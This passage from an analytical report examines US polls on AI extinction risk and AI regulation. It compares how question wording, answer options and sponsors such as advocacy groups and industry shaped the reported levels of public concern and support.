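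Answers vary even more when polls ask for a number. According to AI Impacts, a Public First poll in March 2023 found a median estimate of 1% for the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction within a hundred years. A Rethink poll in June found a median of 15% for extinction by 2100. Extinction within a hundred years must be at least as likely as extinction by 2100, since the longer period includes the shorter one. Opinion may have shifted between March and June, but differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Public First's respondents chose from six options, of which 1% was the third-lowest, and people with no firm estimate may have picked something near the middle of the list. Rethink's question was part of a survey about a public statement on extinction risk, which may have made the danger seem more serious.

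People can think human extinction is unlikely and still be concerned, because even a 1% chance of it would be a very serious risk. In the same Public First poll, 56% were worried about AI but only 28% saw a real risk that it could lead to a breakdown of civilisation. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" can mean at least three things: that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that one feels anxious about it. Similarly, respondents only had to think the danger was possible to agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement. When Rethink Priorities asked that spring how likely a catastrophe was within a set period, far fewer than 61% expected one.

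Naming a cause can raise concern too. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race without naming a threat, and 43% were concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons causing it, 66% were concerned, even though anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war has reason to fear extinction in general. Naming AI raised concern by only three points, which could be chance. Respondents evidently found nuclear war much easier to imagine than extinction by AI.

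### AI on its own and in a list

Most of the polls on AI and human survival ask about AI alone, which gives no idea of how it compares with other fears. YouGov's second poll asked about nine possible causes of extinction:

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
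| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| An asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

AI ranked in the middle of the nine threats. A quarter of respondents were concerned about aliens, which suggests that "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. One in ten were concerned about all nine threats.

Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last of the five named threats with 4%, behind pandemics (8%) and asteroids. This format doesn't record second choices, so someone who feared AI almost as much as nuclear war would count towards YouGov's 46% but not Rethink's 4%. Among the seven dangers that Public First's respondents rated, AI ranked sixth for worry and last for the risk to civilisation.

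The 2017 Morning Consult result also looks much less alarming when compared with a poll that offered a list of threats. Half of Morning Consult's respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, but they had only that statement to consider. Six years later, after ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar, only 4% chose AI when Rethink named the alternatives. The two questions were not identical, but it is hard to believe that half the country ranked AI above nuclear war in 2017.

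Few people seemed to think much about the danger in daily life. Rethink found that 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, while 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every harm from AI, so daily worry about extinction was presumably rarer.

Pollsters measure an issue's salience, or how much it is on people's minds without prompting, by asking an open question. Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country and sorts their answers into categories. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% between January and July 2026. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. The technology category covers more than AI, but Gallup may have counted some people worried about AI elsewhere,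 such as under jobs.

Gallup's July poll came before September's alarming news, but AI doesn't seem to have become a leading issue for voters afterwards. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported in late October that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. It also cited a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community, so AI can matter a lot to people when it affects where they live.

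People can take the danger from AI seriously without naming it when Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", since someone who expects AI to threaten humanity in 20 years could sensibly name inflation. But because few people name AI, we can't tell much about how people will vote from the large majorities in prompted polls, such as the eight in ten who told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control is highly important.

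### Do people have settled beliefs about this?

If most Americans rarely think about AI and extinction, they may have no real opinion on it and make one up when polled. Rethink Priorities warned that answers to its own poll might be "pseudo-opinions" because the topic is complicated and unfamiliar. Such answers would depend heavily on small details of the question and might change within a week.

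Some of the 2023 results fit that description, including the very different estimates of the chance of extinction and the opposite findings on whether AI would do more harm or good. Even nearly identical questions could produce different answers. Monmouth and Rethink both asked about a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and support was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink's.

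The polls also differed on which age group was more worried. In Monmouth's January poll, older people were more worried than younger people. In April, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern may have risen among the young between the two polls, but it is unlikely to have fallen sharply among the old. The polls' different samples are a more plausible explanation, so neither poll alone is reliable evidence of which age group is more worried.

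However, the overall level of worry was fairly stable when pollsters asked similar questions, which would not happen if people were answering at random. YouGov's 46% changed little with a new sample, a new order of questions and the option to call extinction impossible. Another firm, Conjointly, got similar results with the same question. In June 2023, Rethink and YouGov separately asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 59% agreed in Rethink's poll and 55% in YouGov's.

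YouGov's experiment on a proposed six-month pause in some AI development offers weaker evidence. YouGov randomly assigned respondents to a question with no arguments, one that cited technology leaders' fears, or one that also gave critics' replies. Support for the pause was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. Each group had only about 330 people, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is more than seven points, and the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. YouGov had also used the second version in its first poll, shortly after the leaders' open letter came out, and support then was 69%, eight points higher than in the experiment.

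The polls suggest that worry about AI does not come only from ignorance. Monmouth did not find less worry among people who had heard a lot about AI, and later polls found more worry among people who reported knowing more about AI or using it more. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Quinnipiac's respondents rated their own knowledge. Age may explain part of YouGov's difference, since younger people tend to use AI more.

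The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt precise figures, especially people's estimates of the odds of extinction, and small differences between polls. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the broader finding that around half of Americans in 2023 expressed some worry about human survival when asked. But different pollsters may get the same result because the same question provokes the same first reaction, and none of these polls tested whether respondents would keep their view after hearing a good argument against it.

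## Do polls commissioned by advocacy groups find more alarm?

Polls commissioned by groups that campaign for caution on AI sometimes report more alarm than independent polls, but much of the difference seems to come from the questions and answer options. When these groups ask about regulation and mention its drawbacks, they find less support than some independent pollsters do. Polls commissioned by the technology industry can similarly favour the industry's preferred policy.

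### The 76% and the missing answer

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to campaign for caution, launched in August 2023 with a poll. YouGov had surveyed 1,001 voters online for the institute from 18 to 21 July. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 76% "believe" AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Monmouth had used the same words in January and found 55% worried.

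The two polls gave respondents different answer choices, though. The AIPI column below follows AI Impacts' list. The last column comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which surveyed 1,989 adults about AI causing the end of the human race.

| Answer | Monmouth, January 2023 | AIPI, July 2023 | YouGov, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | not offered | 24% | not offered |
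| Very | 25% | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat | 30% | 33% | 25% |
| Not too or not very | 28% | not listed | 24% |
| Not at all | 16% | 18% | 23% |
| Total worried or concerned | 55% | 76% | 43% |

The Monmouth and AIPI polls nearly agree at both ends of the scale. About a quarter of respondents in each poll chose the most worried answer, and 16% and 18% were not worried at all. The gap comes from the people in between, who split about evenly between "somewhat" and "not too" in Monmouth's poll. AIPI's answers, as listed by AI Impacts, include three degrees of concern and only one of unconcern, so mildly sceptical people had to call themselves either somewhat concerned or not concerned at all. These four answers add up to 94%, so if AI Impacts left one out, at most about 6% of respondents chose it.

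The missing answer could explain the whole 21-point gap only if about two thirds of the people who told AIPI they were "somewhat concerned" would have told Monmouth they were "not too worried". That is plausible but unproven. Taken literally, the labels also show a difference in strong concern, since 43% of AIPI's respondents were at least very concerned, compared with 25% of Monmouth's. But "very" was Monmouth's top answer and AIPI's second, and people may choose partly by an answer's position. Only an experiment with both scales could settle this.

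The polls also differed in that AIPI sampled voters online, Monmouth sampled adults by telephone, and six months of heavy AI news separated them. YouGov's own results suggest that neither the online method nor the news explains much of the gap. In its polls, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race in April 2023 and 43% in November, both well below AIPI's figure. The wording probably explains some of that difference, because YouGov asked whether AI "will cause" the end, a stronger claim than that it could pose a threat.

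AIPI's announcement also replaced "concerned" with "believe". The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* passed this on by reporting that 76% "thought" AI could pose the threat. Readers of either text could not tell that the largest group was only somewhat concerned.

The announcement also gave two figures for the share who believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% in its opening line and 86% further down. The higher figure matches AI Impacts' list and includes the 33% who thought a catastrophe only "somewhat likely". The announcement contrasted 72% who wanted to slow AI down with 8% who wanted to speed it up, but AI Impacts lists these numbers under different questions, and the opposing figure to the 72% is 12%. This correction makes little difference, but a poll's topline results are safer to quote than its press release.

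### One sentence, three sponsors

Three sponsors asked Americans about the same statement within two months, which provides a cleaner test. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published the statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In early June, YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) and Rethink Priorities (2023) each asked whether people agreed with it, and AIPI asked in July.

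| Poll, 2023 | Respondents, all online | Agree | Disagree | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 1–5 June | 2,000 adult citizens | 55% | 18% | 37 points |
| Rethink Priorities, 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | 59% | 26% | 33 points |
| AIPI, 18–21 July | 1,001 voters | 70% | 11% | 59 points |

The gap between the YouGov and Rethink Priorities results seems to come from how many people took a side. In YouGov's poll, 27% of respondents were not sure, while in Rethink's 12% were neutral, and both agreement and disagreement were higher. Rethink also drew its sample from Prolific again and used a statistical model to estimate the views of all adults. AI Impacts warns that Rethink may have an agenda, but on this question Rethink's poll found the smallest lead of agreement over disagreement.

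AIPI's result is harder to explain. YouGov conducted both its own poll and AIPI's, so the choice of polling firm can't explain the 15-point difference, which is far outside the margin of error of about four points. Voters may be more willing than other citizens to give an opinion, but that should have raised both agreement and disagreement, and disagreement was seven points lower.

The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. In YouGov's published results, the statement follows questions about jobs, schools and AI-generated images. In AI Impacts' list of AIPI's results, it follows questions about accidental catastrophe and the threat to the human race. If that list reflects the order of AIPI's questionnaire, respondents had already spent several minutes thinking about dangers. More people may also have heard of the statement during the six weeks between the polls, which could explain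 some of the gap. No published result shows how much either factor mattered.

Rethink's poll also shows that a sponsor's summary can greatly affect how alarming the findings look. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, respondents gave an average of 26% and a median of 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people chose exactly zero. A campaigner could have put the 26% in a headline, but Rethink Priorities warned that the average could mislead and recommended showing the full range of answers. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) argued that people's true estimates must be well below 15%, because people consider several other dangers more serious.

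### A federal regulator

AIPI's first poll found nearly the same support as Monmouth's for a federal agency to regulate AI, but much less opposition. Monmouth found 55% in favour and 41% opposed, while AIPI found 56% in favour and 14% opposed. AIPI could therefore advertise a margin of "more than 3:1".

The Hill reported that the other 30% of AIPI's respondents were unsure, whereas only about 4% of Monmouth's took no side. Offering an unsure option must explain some of the difference in opposition, but it can't easily explain all of it, because nearly all of AIPI's unsure voters would have to be opponents to match Monmouth's result. Monmouth's comparison with the Food and Drug Administration could have put some people off, but Rethink Priorities used a similar comparison and found 70% in favour and 21% against, so the size of the opposition in Monmouth's poll remains unexplained.

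### The newer advocacy polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In its *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 56% were more concerned than excited about AI and 18% were more excited, down from 62% and 21% in 2023. Pew, an independent pollster, found a slightly smaller share, 52%, more concerned in the same month, although it also let people say they were equally concerned and excited.

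Some independent polls found more support than AIPI did for checking AI systems before release. A week after AIPI's poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported the views of 1,690 adults:

| Poll, 2026 | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June | Independent review before release | 89% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% |
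| AIPI, June | Required government review, rather than voluntary review | 65% |
| AIPI, June | Government safety testing, after arguments for and against | 59% |

The proposals are not identical, and Quinnipiac polled during September's alarming news, but the question format probably matters too. AIPI told respondents that critics feared government testing would slow American AI development and give officials too much influence over companies. It also let them answer "not sure", and 18% did.

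AIPI got its highest figures on questions that included no opposing arguments. Support ranged from 55% to 71% on the eight proposals presented with arguments for and against, while agreement ranged from 82% to 86% on three agree/disagree statements presented without them. One of these statements was that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The 84% who agreed may include people who doubted that the risk was serious but saw no harm in Congress addressing it.

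The alternative offered had an even larger effect. When people chose between a temporary ban on building more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When they chose between the same ban and mandatory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban. A campaigner for a ban could quote the 63% accurately and still mislead people. The AI Policy Institute published both results, and its summary of the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledged that the size of the majority for oversight "depends on the question".

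However, that summary overstates how tough the main questions were. It describes them as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the question in which 78% chose safety measures and 8% chose no regulation had none. That question mentioned that safety measures would help prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, but no drawbacks.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the 2023 pause, commissioned the consultancy Bryson Gillette to poll 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The descriptions covered both benefits and risks, but respondents also read that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. Few respondents could have had settled views on such systems,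 so the descriptions may have shaped their answers.

In the main result, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, at least for now. Transformer, a news outlet whose publisher receives money from the institute, reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the 64% comprised 30% who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and 34% who wanted proof of safety and control first.

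The Future of Life Institute's results on regulation in general resemble those of Gallup, an independent pollster. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. When Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should keep safety and data security rules or put speed first, 80% preferred to keep the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

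The institute's president, Max Tegmark, then overstated what the 5% showed. In a press release, the Future of Life Institute quoted him as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes respondents who were undecided and others who accepted companies developing superhuman AI through normal business processes. In total, 16% of respondents accepted either that or the fastest possible development.

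### An industry poll

TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted one national AI policy instead of separate state laws. Morning Consult polled 1,978 registered voters for TechNet in November 2025. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% preferred a single national policy and 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own" policies. Respondents could not say they were unsure.

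Respondents then answered about a dozen more questions, most of which promoted a national standard or stressed the problems with differing state laws. When they were given the original choice again "after learning more", support for a national policy rose to 75%, which TechNet used as its headline figure. The arguments changed few minds, so the wording of the original choice probably mattered more.

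TechNet changed the question in another of its headline findings. In the poll, 68% of respondents agreed that state and local authorities "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet's summary dropped the word "national", which turned doubts about states handling national security into opposition to state safety rules.

That same month, the Institute for Family Studies, which opposed a measure in Congress to override state AI laws, reported the opposite result from a YouGov poll, in which voters rejected the measure by three to one. Both results could be accurate, because someone may want a single national standard but not want to lose state protections before one exists. Half of AIPI's respondents in June 2026 took roughly that position, saying that states should be able to regulate AI until Congress passes a law.

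Some campaigners include their argument in the question. The progressive group Demand Progress (2025) told Democratic voters that the bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans, then asked what Democratic leaders should do. 71% wanted the leaders to oppose the bill, but their answers may reflect their views of Trump as much as their views of AI.

### Do a named pollster and a published topline settle the matter?

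Sponsors can point out that they hire established firms and publish full results. YouGov's involvement in the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) 2023 poll is a reason to trust the sampling and weighting, but a reputable firm can still ask a lopsided question for a client. By 2026 AIPI was running its own survey with respondents from Cint, a marketplace for online panels. AIPI defended its method by citing its attention checks, its use of several framings and its publication of every question. Publishing the questions is the most useful of these safeguards because it lets outsiders find problems themselves.

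Published results do not reveal polls that a sponsor never released. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities and the progressive pollster Data for Progress may decide whether to publish a poll based on its results. AIPI had an obvious motive to be selective, since its launch announcement said it aimed to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to use polling to press lawmakers to act, but there is no direct evidence that it suppressed a poll. Unreported questions are also common elsewhere. YouGov left 45 out of its June 2023 results and Rethink Priorities left out three, possibly because those questions concerned other subjects.

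Advocates can find alarming numbers in polls they didn't commission. In *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*, the Future of Life Institute's Landon Klein used the independent Reuters/Ipsos result to argue for action. In 2025, the institute's summary cited a March YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race, but did not mention that YouGov had found 46% concerned in April 2023.
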